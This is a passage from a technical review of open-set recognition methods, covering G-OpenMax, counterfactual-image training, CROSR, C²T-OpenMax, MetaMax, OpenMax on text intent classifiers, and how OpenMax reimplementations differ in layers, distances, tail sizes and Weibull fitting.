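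The Weibull fit for class K + 1 makes the method depend even more on the synthetic examples. When the unknown class is among the top-ranked classes, an image far from the average synthetic example loses some of its unknown activation. A novel image can therefore get a lower unknown score because it doesn't look like the generated ones.

### Digits, symbols and openness

Ge and colleagues tested the method on two collections of handwritten characters. MNIST has 70,000 images of the ten digits, and they treated six digits as known and four as unknown. HASYv2 has 369 classes of symbols, including Latin and Greek letters. They kept the classes with at least 500 examples and used 60 as known and 35 as unknown. In both collections, they used 60% of each class's images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over three folds. A single GAN had trouble converging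 when trained on 60 classes, so they trained several on random sets of 20 classes and pooled the generated images.

They plotted the results against openness, a measure of how many of the test classes are unknown:

openness = 1 − √(2 × N_train / (N_recognise + N_test))

N_train is the number of training classes, N_recognise is the number the system has to recognise, and N_test is the number in the test. With six known digits and no unknown ones, openness is 1 − √(12/12) = 0. With all four unknown digits, it is 1 − √(12/16) ≈ 13.4%.

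The paper gives the openness of all its ablation experiments as 13.04. No number of unknown digits from one to four produces that value, so it is probably a misprint of 13.40. The printed value doesn't fit HASYv2 either, where the formula gives 12.0% for 60 known and 35 unknown classes. That result agrees with *C²T-OpenMax* (2026), a method for identifying WiFi devices by their radio signals, which reports 12.01% for the same proportions, with 12 known and 7 unknown devices.

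Openness is calculated from the number of classes and does not account for how similar they are. In the WiFi experiment, the scores of the tested methods did not fall steadily as the number of unknown devices rose from one to seven.

On MNIST, the F-measure of a softmax threshold fell quickly as openness increased, while that of G-OpenMax stayed high. With the best threshold, G-OpenMax's accuracy on unknown images was nearly 10 percentage points higher than OpenMax's. A method can raise its accuracy on unknown images by rejecting more images overall, so accuracy on known classes matters too. G-OpenMax also did better than OpenMax on known classes at the very large tail sizes that Ge and colleagues plotted.

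The comparison may still have put OpenMax at a disadvantage. The ablation experiments used α = 2 on MNIST. At that setting, OpenMax can reject an image with a positive top logit only through the threshold, whereas the unknown class in G-OpenMax has its own logit and can still receive the highest probability.

### Separating the two sources of gain

G-OpenMax combines synthetic examples with Weibull recalibration. To tell their effects apart, Ge and colleagues also tested G-SoftMax, which trains on the synthetic class but uses ordinary softmax.

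| | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Known images only | Softmax | OpenMax |
| Known and synthetic images | G-SoftMax | G-OpenMax |

At the highest openness on MNIST, G-SoftMax and OpenMax had about the same F-measure, and both beat the softmax threshold. On these digits, synthetic examples alone therefore helped about as much as recalibration alone. G-OpenMax, which uses both, did better than either method, which suggests that synthetic examples and recalibration are partly complementary.

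Comparing softmax with G-SoftMax tests the effect of the synthetic examples better than comparing OpenMax with G-OpenMax, because only the training changes. G-OpenMax also replaces OpenMax's sum of removed activation with a learned logit, and the experiments do not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the synthetic images.

Ge and colleagues had expected a larger benefit on HASYv2, since more classes allow more varied mixtures, but the poor quality of the generated symbols held back both G-SoftMax and G-OpenMax. Accuracy on unknown digits kept improving up to a tail size of 60 images, while large tails worked badly on HASYv2, which they also attributed to the poor quality of the symbols. Class size may explain this difference better. Sixty images are 1.4% of the roughly 4,200 training images per digit in MNIST, but 20% of the 300 training images in a HASYv2 class with 500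 examples.

### Why ImageNet showed no clear gain

Ge and colleagues repeated Bendale and Boult's ImageNet experiment and saw no obvious improvement from G-OpenMax. Some mixtures of ImageNet classes had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others looked like a single class. If that class isn't the one with the largest entry in the code, the selection rule wrongly adds an ordinary-looking picture of a known class to the unknown examples.

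They attributed the failure to the variety of images in ImageNet. Digits are all made of strokes, which a generator can recombine, but a baseball and a shark have few parts in common, so mixing their codes works little better than mixing their pixels.

The method assumes that unknown classes share properties with the known ones, so mixtures of known classes can stand in for them. Ge and colleagues stated this assumption and excluded objects from other datasets. The MNIST results support it, since a generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes like 8 and 9, two of the digits left out of its training. But MNIST is an unusually favourable test because every unknown is another digit.

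### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, generated unknown examples by altering real images instead of mixing classes. A counterfactual image resembles a real one but differs just enough to fall outside that image's class.

Their GAN has an additional network, the encoder, which converts an image x into a short list of numbers E(x), its latent point. The generator G converts a latent point z back into an image. To make a counterfactual, they start at the latent point of a random training image and move in small steps to reduce this quantity:

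‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(v_K))

Here v₁ to v_K are the logits that a classifier trained on the known classes gives the image G(z). The squared distance keeps the result close to the original, and the logarithm pushes all the known logits down. The logarithm is 10.07 for a dog image with logits 10, 7 and 6, and 0.34 for an image with three logits of −2.

Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images in each experiment and retrained the classifier with them as an unknown class. That class has a constant logit of 0, so the network learns to give the known classes logits well below 0 for unknown inputs. This fixes the zero point of the logits, which affects OpenMax's results but is not determined by ordinary training. The method uses no class means or Weibull fits. Its score for an input is the probability of the unknown class minus the highest probability of a known class.

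Neal and colleagues compared four methods by AUROC, averaged over five random choices of known classes:

| Test | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | G-OpenMax variant | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.819 | 0.827 |
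| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Both have six known classes and four unknown ones, as does MNIST. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four known non-animal classes, plus 10 or 50 unknown animal classes from a related dataset. TinyImageNet has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones.

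Training on counterfactual images ranked first in all six tests, but the gains were small. On CIFAR-10 its lead over OpenMax was 0.004, while the standard deviation across the five splits was about 0.04 for each method. That spread partly reflects differences in difficulty between the splits, so it may overstate the uncertainty in the lead. Neal and colleagues describe subtracting the highest known-class probability only for their own method, so some of its lead may come from this scoring rule.

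The G-OpenMax column, marked with an asterisk, reports results from a reimplementation that uses Neal and colleagues' own encoder and generator. It blends the latent points of two random training images and keeps the resulting image if the classifier's highest probability for it is below 0.5. This avoids training on clear images of cats as unknowns, but it selects images that confuse the classifier, like the blurred photograph that could be a dog or a cat. Neal and colleagues also modified OpenMax by dropping its rank weight.

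On MNIST, Generative OpenMax's AUROC is only 0.003 higher than OpenMax's, whereas Ge and colleagues reported a lead of 10 points. The two figures measure different things, since AUROC covers every threshold and images from both known and unknown classes. Still, such a small gain suggests that part of the earlier lead depended on the settings.

The table also complicates the explanation for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where an unknown cat may resemble a known dog, the variant scored 0.020 below OpenMax. On CIFAR+50, where the known classes are vehicles, it scored 0.023 above. Blends of trucks and ships do not resemble animals, so generated examples can help without looking like the unknown classes. Training on them may shrink the region the network accepts around the known classes. Neal and colleagues give no standard deviations for CIFAR+50, so this evidence is only suggestive.

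On every test except MNIST, later networks raised the score of a plain softmax threshold far more than counterfactual images did. The 2026 figures below come from *TriScore* (2026) for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and from van den Bergh and colleagues for the other two tests.

| Test | Softmax threshold, 2018 | Counterfactual images, 2018 | Softmax threshold, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
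| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.838 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.916 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.586 | 0.717 |

The random splits and training details differ between the papers, but on CIFAR-10 the change since 2018 is eight times the gain from counterfactual images. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that classify known classes better also tend to separate them better from unknown ones, which is a likely reason for the change. Synthetic examples may have helped partly in this way, since counterfactual training raised accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes from 80.1% to 82.1%. But the G-OpenMax variant raised accuracy to 81.6% and was still worse than OpenMax at ranking unknown images.

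### From generated images to generated features

Later researchers continued to generate unknown examples, but of different kinds. In *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, Moon, Park and colleagues (2022) found that classifiers had little trouble with images from GANs. They added harder examples from a network that imitates the classifier, and reported better AUROC and F-scores than earlier methods.

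*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) generates deep features, the numbers that enter a network's last layer, instead of realistic images. Its discriminator itself decides whether an input is unknown. On TinyImageNet, the version that generates features reached an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.795 for the version that generates pixels.

Kong and Ramanan used real unknown images to choose when to stop training the discriminator, because it loses its ability to separate known inputs from generated ones if training continues too long. On street scenes, a discriminator trained with only generated features as unknown examples scored 0.709, slightly below a softmax threshold at 0.721. Adding real unknown pixels to its training raised the score to 0.885.

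G-OpenMax's reputation has also suffered from comparisons that mix scores from different experiments. Kong and Ramanan's table lists it at 0.675 on CIFAR-10, next to 0.811 for OpenMax. The 0.675 is the score Neal and colleagues reported in 2018 for their variant of G-OpenMax, when OpenMax scored 0.695 on the same network.

Since then, much of the work has moved to diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise and can follow a text prompt. Dream-OOD, a method in the thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), samples new points in the space a text-to-image model uses for its prompts and turns them into photorealistic outliers. *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model toward images unlike the training data. *The Finer the Better* (2025) uses the prompt "an image of an unknown class" and lists the known classes as things to avoid.

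These generators can produce convincing natural images, which removes the obstacle that stopped G-OpenMax on ImageNet. They also change what the method demonstrates, because a large diffusion model has usually been trained on pictures of many of the supposedly unknown classes, whereas a GAN trained on six digits has seen only those digits. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), 20 of the 90 kinds of object painted into the training images also occur in the test sets. Performance dropped when training used fewer kinds of object, which the paper attributes to lower diversity and not to the loss of the overlapping kinds. Using only a quarter of the synthetic objects preserved most of the benefit, with no measurable loss on known classes.

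*BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial outliers from the features of known classes instead of generating images, and it needs no real unknowns. Researchers still use GANs for specialised data such as radar signals, where *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) varies physical properties of drones to generate unknown types that form separate clusters. There is still little evidence at ImageNet scale for the approach that G-OpenMax began. When Bisgin and colleagues compared open-set methods at that scale in 2024, they relied almost entirely on real negative examples and left most artificial ones to future work.

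## Variants that change the features or what the Weibull model is fitted to

G-OpenMax changes the network's training images. Other variants train only on known classes and change other parts of OpenMax. CROSR changes the features used to measure distance, C²T-OpenMax changes how the network is trained and which examples are used for calibration, and MetaMax changes what the Weibull distribution describes. When one of these variants beats OpenMax, the gain may come mostly from better features rather than from the Weibull fit. Running the same network with and without the fit would show how much the fit contributes. None of the papers that introduced these variants reports that test, but some of their comparisons provide partial evidence.

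### CROSR: adding a compressed description of the image

Training encourages a classifier to keep only the information that separates its known classes. If the network discards the details that distinguish foxes from dogs, a fox can produce logits close to the dog mean. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROSR, which trains the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, to try to preserve such details.

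Their network has a side branch after each main block of layers. On the image datasets, each branch compresses the block's output to 32 channels, and a decoder uses the results to rebuild the image. Training minimises the sum of the classification error and the reconstruction error, using known classes only. CROSR then takes the largest value in each channel, joins these numbers, z, to the logits, y, and measures the distance to the class mean in the longer list:

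d_i = ‖[y, z] − μ_i‖

The remaining steps follow OpenMax, and CROSR's published formula repeats OpenMax's reversed weight. Suppose the dog class has mean logits (10, 7, 6) and its two compressed numbers have mean (2, −5). A fox input with logits (9, 7, 6) is 1 unit from the dog mean under OpenMax. If its compressed numbers are (8, 3), its distance under CROSR is √(1² + 6² + 8²) ≈ 10.0.

Yoshihashi and colleagues trained networks on all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, then doubled the 10,000-image test set by adding images from other sources. For MNIST, these were handwritten characters from other alphabets (Omniglot), digits covered in noise, and pure noise. For CIFAR-10, they were four sets of photographs from other collections. F1 in the table is the F-measure averaged over the ten known classes and the unknown class. The CIFAR-10 scores are averages over the four sets.

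| Training | Detector | Omniglot | Noisy digits | Pure noise | CIFAR-10, plain network | CIFAR-10, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | Softmax threshold | 0.592 | 0.641 | 0.826 | 0.645 | 0.699 |
| Classification only | OpenMax | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.890 | 0.667 | 0.703 |
| With reconstruction | Softmax threshold | 0.595 | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| With reconstruction | OpenMax | 0.780 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.663 | 0.732 |
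| With reconstruction | CROSR | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.735 |

The last two rows use the same training, so the difference between them comes from including the compressed numbers in the distance. On CIFAR-10, this raises the score by 0.069 with the plain network but by only 0.003 with DenseNet, a much deeper network. On MNIST, it raises the score by at most 0.013.

Reconstruction training also helps by changing the logits themselves. On Omniglot, it raised the softmax threshold's score by 0.003 and OpenMax's by 0.100, so the better features helped almost only OpenMax, which measures distance. On noisy digits, it raised the softmax score by 0.160, and switching to OpenMax added only 0.015 more. Both detectors used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which may have suited one better than the other.

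These comparisons indicate that part of the gain comes from OpenMax as a whole. They don't show whether the Weibull fit is necessary, because none of them tests the class means and distances without it.

The features have to be compact as well as informative. Adding the side branches' output to the distance lowered the average CIFAR-10 score from 0.659 to 0.628 when the branches did not compress the features. Yoshihashi and colleagues had expected compression to matter because outliers are harder to detect in spaces with many dimensions.

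They also replaced the distance to the class mean with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. With the same CROSR features, the score rose from 0.827 to 0.976 on noisy digits and from 0.826 to 0.979 on pure noise, but fell from 0.793 to 0.702 on Omniglot. The features therefore contained information about noise that the distance to a single mean did not capture.

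CROSR's advantage was smaller when the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.899, compared with 0.894 for OpenMax in Neal et al.'s 2018 experiments. The standard deviation across trials was 0.018.

### C²T-OpenMax: tighter classes and stricter calibration

Small manufacturing differences between WiFi devices leave traces in their signals. A classifier can learn to identify devices from these traces, but it also has to reject devices it has never seen. *C2T-OpenMax* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts OpenMax to this task.

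The network used with C²T-OpenMax trains partly on artificial signals that simulate different rooms and noise levels. It classifies some of these signals correctly but with low confidence. OpenMax's calibration treats them like any other correct example, so they can shift the class mean and fill the tail that the Weibull model is fitted to. C²T-OpenMax makes two changes to prevent this.

The first applies during training. It adds a penalty, called centre loss, that pulls the deep features f(x) of each example toward the centre c of its class:

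loss = classification loss + 0.005 × average of ½‖f(x) − c‖²

The second applies during calibration. C²T-OpenMax computes the class mean and fits the Weibull model using only examples that the network classifies correctly with a softmax probability above 0.8. The tail is the largest 5% of the remaining distances, so it covers the same share of every class. The distance is the Euclidean distance divided by 200, plus the cosine distance.

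In the worked fit for dogs, the five largest distances were 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with a shift of 5. Suppose stricter calibration excludes the two farthest dogs because their probabilities are below 0.8, and the next two dogs lie at 5 and 4. If the mean barely moves and the tail size stays at five, the tail becomes 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. With a shift of 3, the curve keeps its shape and moves two units toward the mean. F rises from 0.94 to 0.997 for the raccoon, but also from 0.53 to 0.91 for a dog at distance 8. Stricter calibration therefore rejects more unknown inputs at the risk of rejecting unusual members of the class.

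At test time, let k* be the known class with the highest revised probability. The decision rule is:

- Answer "unknown" if P(unknown) > P(k*) or P(k*) < γ.
- Otherwise, answer k*.

The threshold γ serves the same purpose as ε in OpenMax. Zhang and colleagues chose γ by classification accuracy on validation signals from known devices, so they needed no unknown examples. But if rejecting a known device counts as an error, raising γ can never improve that accuracy, so no value of γ would do better than 0 by this criterion alone. They do not report the value they used.

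They tested each change separately with 12 known and 7 unknown devices:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 83.60% | 0.9018 | 0.9004 |
| With centre loss | 88.25% | 0.9534 | 0.9505 |
| With confidence screening | 90.73% | 0.9751 | 0.9744 |
| With both | 95.91% | 0.9905 | 0.9860 |

Accuracy here counts both correctly named known devices and correctly rejected unknown ones.

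Confidence screening leaves the network unchanged, so its gain of 7.1 percentage points must come from the class means, the Weibull fits or both. This is the clearest evidence among these variants that calibration matters. The gain may not depend on the Weibull curve, though, because a simple limit on the distance to the improved means might have worked as well. Centre loss changes the features, so a softmax threshold might have gained just as much from it, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

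A second experiment, with 15 known and 4 unknown devices, suggests that ordinary OpenMax contributed little. Averaged over eight groups of locations, accuracy was 77.2% for ordinary OpenMax, 77.6% for a softmax threshold and 89.3% for C²T-OpenMax. The best of the other methods, which trains the network to separate known classes from open space, averaged 84.8%. It beat C²T-OpenMax only at a location with severe signal reflections, where C²T-OpenMax scored 80.5%, less than one percentage point above ordinary OpenMax.

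### MetaMax: fitting the logits of the other classes

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *MetaMax*, removed the class means and distances altogether. For each known class j, their calibration has three steps:

1. Collect the logits of the correctly classified training images of class j.
2. Delete the logit of class j from each list. The remaining logits are the "non-match scores".
3. Pool these scores and fit a Weibull distribution to the q highest.

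With 300 dog images and three classes, the pool for "dog" contains 600 logits, because each image contributes one for cat and one for horse. The fit uses only the q highest, so it uses no more values than an OpenMax fit with the same tail size, although Lyu and colleagues argued that the extra data would make the fit more accurate.

At test time, MetaMax leaves the highest logit unchanged. For each other class among the top β, with i as its rank, it multiplies the logit v_i by this weight:

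ω_i = 1 − ((β − i) / β) × exp(−(v_i / λ_i)^κ_i)

As in OpenMax, the removed amounts form the logit of the unknown class. MetaMax rejects the input if that class has the highest probability after softmax.

Lyu and colleagues justified using logits with a plot for SVHN. Among images of the digit 4, those with a higher logit for "3" tended to lie farther from the mean of class 4, so a high non-match score can stand in for a large distance.

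However, leaving the top logit unchanged makes it hard to reject weak matches. The raccoon has the logits 4, 1 and 0. With β = 3, MetaMax can move at most a third of the "cat" logit to the unknown class, giving it a logit of at most 0.33, while "dog" keeps its 4. The probability of "unknown" therefore stays below 0.03, regardless of the Weibull fits. With six known classes, β = 6 and five equal, positive runner-up logits, the unknown class can win only if each runner-up logit exceeds 60% of the top logit. Based on this derivation from the pseudocode, MetaMax detects inputs that resemble several classes better than inputs that resemble none.

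The reported F1 scores nevertheless favour MetaMax. Lyu and colleagues split the datasets as Neal and colleagues did, with six known classes in all but TinyImageNet, and averaged five runs. The scores below are for DenseNet:

| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

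MetaMax also beat OpenMax on all four datasets with two other networks, ResNet and VGGNet. Across the 12 comparisons, its lead ranged from 0.024 to 0.066. Lyu and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs.

The softmax baseline apparently never rejects an input. If a network labels every known digit correctly and spreads the unknown ones evenly over the six known classes, each known class has an F1 of 0.75 and the unknown class has 0. The average over the seven classes is 0.643, almost exactly the reported score for MNIST. The gap between softmax and MetaMax therefore doesn't show that MetaMax is better than softmax with a rejection threshold.

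MetaMax's AUROC was 0.997 on MNIST, 0.977 on SVHN, 0.938 on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 on TinyImageNet. Lyu and colleagues give no AUROC figures for OpenMax on the same networks, only curves that show MetaMax separating the unknown class better than OpenMax. Their table includes G-OpenMax, but uses the 2018 scores, which came from a different network.

The choice of q made almost no difference in Lyu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. When they raised q from 2 to 30, F1 stayed between 0.7109 and 0.7114, and AUROC changed by about 0.0001. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the Weibull fit has little effect.

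CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with six known classes each pool contains up to 25,000 scores, and even the 30 highest are only about 0.1% of the pool. Most runner-up logits at test time probably lie well below these scores, where the exponential in the weight is close to 1. The weight is then about i / β, a fixed discount for each rank that doesn't depend on the fitted parameters. If the exponential is a misprint for F, which OpenMax uses, the weight is close to 1 instead, and MetaMax would rarely reject anything. The reported scores fit the fixed discount better. Running MetaMax with the weight set to i / β would test this explanation, but Lyu and colleagues don't report doing this.

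PostMax, a later method from *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, instead adjusts only the highest logit. It divides this logit by the length of the deep feature vector and converts the result into a probability with a generalized Pareto distribution, another model from extreme value theory. Van den Bergh and colleagues explain that the division helps because unknown inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than known ones in large-scale tests.

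### OpenMax on text classifiers

OpenMax needs only a classifier's logits, so it also works with text. Yoshihashi and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia articles, with four known topics and up to ten unknown ones. With ten unknown topics, F1 was 0.460 for a softmax threshold, 0.532 for OpenMax and 0.582 for CROSR. Without unknown topics, the three scores differed by at most 0.002.

More recent tests concern open intent detection, in which a dialogue system must recognise the purpose of a user's request or report that it is unfamiliar. In *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared methods on BERT, a pretrained language model. They used three datasets, Banking (customer questions with 77 intents), OOS (requests with 150 intents) and StackOverflow (programming questions in 20 categories). They treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the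 classes as known and averaged the results over five runs.

OpenMax used a tail size of 20 and α = 10, and both OpenMax and the softmax baseline used a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives Zou and colleagues' method, which learns an ellipsoid around each class in feature space and rejects inputs outside it. All scores are F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Known classes | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | Ellipsoids |
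|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 25% | 50.7 | 56.2 | 77.8 |
| Banking | 50% | 69.0 | 74.4 | 83.7 |
| Banking | 75% | 83.1 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| OOS | 25% | 51.4 | 64.9 | 84.5 |
| OOS | 50% | 78.0 | 80.0 | 88.6 |
| OOS | 75% | 84.3 | 74.6 | 90.2 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 38.1 | 45.4 | 84.4 |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 62.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 76.2 | 79.8 | 88.0 |

OpenMax beat the softmax threshold in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, OOS with 75% known classes, it scored almost 10 points lower. An earlier study, *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), found a similar gap over ten runs, with 71.2 for OpenMax and 83.5 for softmax. The two studies used the same kind of network and overlapping random seeds, so their results are only partly independent.

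Accuracy did not drop in the same way. In the 2025 test, it was 77.1% for OpenMax and 76.9% for softmax. Accuracy counts every request equally, while F1 counts every class equally, so OpenMax may have done very poorly on a few intents but offset this by rejecting more unknown requests. With about 112 known intents, a fall in F1 from 0.9 to 0 on ten of them would lower the average by 8 points.

The tail size may have contributed. OOS has 100 training requests per intent, so a tail of 20 covers at least a fifth of each class, and OpenMax starts to penalise fairly ordinary requests. But the tail covers about 17% of an average Banking class, where OpenMax had no such drop. Neither study tested other tail sizes.

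Zou and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule on OOS that needs no Weibull fit. It draws a ball around each class mean, large enough to cover a chosen share of the training requests, and rejects any request outside the ball of the nearest class. With 97.5% coverage, F1 was 83.2, 85.1 and 87.0 for the three shares of known classes, compared with 64.9, 80.0 and 74.6 for OpenMax. The rule beat OpenMax in all three settings at every coverage they tried of at least 95%.

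The balls used different features from OpenMax, because Zou and colleagues trained the network to place requests with the same intent close together. That training probably explains little of the gap, since the ellipsoid method lost at most 1.3 points when they replaced it with ordinary softmax training, and still beat OpenMax by at least 7 points in each setting. The rest could come from measuring distance in normalised features instead of logits, or from rejecting directly by distance instead of moving activation to an unknown class. Running OpenMax on the normalised features would separate the two.

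Methods that work on images may also lose their advantage on text. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2026) applied COSTARR, a recent open-set method for image classifiers, to BERT and GPT-2 models that sort research papers into 176 subject areas. COSTARR showed no statistically significant gain over a threshold on the highest logit or the highest softmax probability.

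## How reimplementations differ

OpenMax results reported in two papers may come from quite different calculations. Bendale and Boult wrote their released code, OSDN, for Caffe and Python 2. Python 2 reached its end of life in 2020, so later researchers have good reason to use a rewritten version.

Boult's laboratory reimplemented OpenMax in VAST, its shared toolkit. The package's documentation, reproduced in the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *vast*, lists OpenMax and a separate "Multimodal OpenMax" among the toolkit's algorithms. Bisgin and colleagues used VAST for their 2024 comparison and called it the original implementation, although OSDN is older and works differently. PyTorch-OOD is an independent library for out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data.

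| | OSDN | VAST, as Bisgin and colleagues used it | PyTorch-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | Logits | Deep features | Logits |
| Distance | Euclidean, cosine or combined | Cosine, multiplied by a tuned factor κ | Euclidean part has an adjustable weight, 1 by default |
| Weibull fit | libMR | Rewritten libMR | libMR at first, later probably SciPy |
| Tail size η | 20 | 250 to 1,000, tuned | 25 by default |
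| Revised classes α | 10 | 2 to 10, tuned | 10 by default |
| Output used | OpenMax probabilities | Known-class probabilities | Unknown activation |

### Two meanings of "penultimate layer"

In their notes to OSDN, Bendale and Boult write that they "considered fc8 as the pen-ultimate layer", which in AlexNet produces the logits. Bisgin and colleagues instead define the penultimate layer as the one that produces the deep features, just before the last fully connected layer, and attribute this definition to the original paper. Both usages are defensible, but they give OpenMax different vectors to measure.

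The last layer computes the logits as z = Wφ, where φ is the deep features and W is the learned weights (many networks also add a bias). If there are more features than classes, some changes to φ have no effect on z. Suppose the average dog has the deep features (3, 1, 0), and the last layer gives the third number zero weight. An unfamiliar animal with the features (3, 1, 4) gets exactly the same logits as the average dog. Its distance from the dog mean in logits is zero, so OSDN would treat it as a perfect match. Its cosine distance from the mean in deep features is 0.38, which may be enough to reject it.

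The extra sensitivity can also make known inputs look unknown. An ordinary dog against an unusual background may differ from the mean only in features that don't affect the last layer's output, but that difference still increases a distance measured in deep features. Which layer works better therefore depends on whether these features vary more among unknown inputs than among known ones.

Using deep features also removes one of the weaknesses described earlier. Adding a constant to every bias in the last layer changes the cosine distance between logits but doesn't change the deep features, so the class means and Weibull fits stay the same. The revision step still multiplies logits, so its result still depends on that constant.

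The OpenMax implementation in PyTorch-OOD takes one array of numbers for each input and uses it to calculate both the distances and the revised activations. A user cannot switch layers just by passing in deep features, because the code would treat each feature as the score of a class. Measuring distance in one layer and revising the activations of another would require two arrays.

PyTorch-OOD also fits only one Weibull distribution per class, using one list of logits per image, whereas OSDN fits one for each combination of class and crop.

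### Distances with the same name

PyTorch-OOD gives the Euclidean part a weight of 1 by default, but its own example script, *OpenMax*, uses 0.5. The script also sets α to 5 instead of the default 10.

The weight on the Euclidean term can change which of two inputs counts as farther from the mean. The table applies the combined distance from the calibration section, weight × Euclidean + cosine, to the three inputs compared there. Zhang and colleagues used the smaller weight, 1/200, for C²T-OpenMax.

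| Input | Combined distance, weight 1 | Combined distance, weight 1/200 |
|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 10.55 | 0.21 |
| Dog mean doubled | 13.60 | 0.07 |
| Other logits lowered | 17.07 | 0.87 |

The raccoon is the closest of the three with a weight of 1, but the doubled dog mean is closest with a weight of 1/200. A method description that mentions "combined distance" without giving the weight is therefore incomplete.

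The factor κ in the experiments by Bisgin and colleagues is harder to interpret. They multiply the cosine distances between training images and their class mean by κ before fitting the Weibull distribution:

d = κ × (1 − cos(φ, μ))

The effect of multiplying the calibration distances by κ depends on whether the program also multiplies the distances of new inputs. The earlier fit to the dog distances 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with a shift of 5, gave the raccoon an F of 0.94. Doubling the five distances and the shift doubles the scale of the curve and leaves its shape unchanged. If the program also doubles the raccoon's distance, from 10.39 to 20.78, F is still 0.94 and κ has no effect. If the raccoon's distance stays at 10.39, F drops to 0.001. So κ matters only if the program applies it to the calibration distances alone, or if the fitting code uses a shift that does not grow with the data.

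Bisgin and colleagues explain that the training distances "need to be raised" to fit the validation and test data. This is consistent with applying κ only to the calibration distances, since new images usually lie farther from the mean than training images do. But they also describe κ as a way to model more compact classes, whereas raising only the calibration distances enlarges the region that OpenMax accepts. Anyone reproducing the result needs the code to determine where κ was applied.

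### Tail sizes from 20 to 1,000

Bisgin and colleagues chose η, κ and α by grid search. For each of nine networks, they tried 96 combinations: six values of the tail size η, four of κ and four of α. The networks were trained in three ways on each of three divisions of ImageNet into known and unknown classes.

Every selected tail size was at least 250, and four of the nine were 1,000, the largest value in the grid. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so a tail of 1,000 covers more than three quarters of it. With that tail size, an F of 0.5 for the 1,224 correctly classified tenches from the calibration section would mean that an input is farther from the mean than about 59% of them. With OSDN's tail of 20, the same F means that the input is farther from the mean than 99.2% of them. Extreme value theory offers little justification for fitting a Weibull curve to most of a class,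 although the curve may still describe the distances well enough to be useful.

The large tail sizes and the values of κ, all between 1.5 and 2.3, probably need to be used together. A longer tail makes F rise nearer to the mean, while κ moves the rise back outward by increasing the calibration distances. An implementation of OpenMax that uses the tail size of 1,000 without κ could therefore reject many ordinary images.

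The search selected α = 10 for four networks, 5 for three, and 3 and 2 for one each. Bisgin and colleagues saw no clear trend in most of the settings and concluded that each new dataset or application needs its own search. Their search measured how many known images the network labelled correctly while accepting at most a given share of negative images, which came from classes outside the known ones. They had set aside some ImageNet classes to provide these negative images for validation. Someone without examples of unknown classes could not run this search and would have to use default settings.

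OpenOOD, a benchmark suite for out-of-distribution detection, has an automatic search mode, off by default, that tries a list of settings on a validation set that includes out-of-distribution examples. Scores from a method with tuned settings are not directly comparable to scores from one with fixed settings, even if both come from the same suite.

### Replacing libMR

OSDN fits its Weibull distributions with libMR, which has become difficult to install. libMR's Python version wraps compiled code, and *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library* explains how to build it with Cython, a tool for connecting Python to compiled programs. The installation instructions for OpenOOD 1.5 still include libMR as a separate step.

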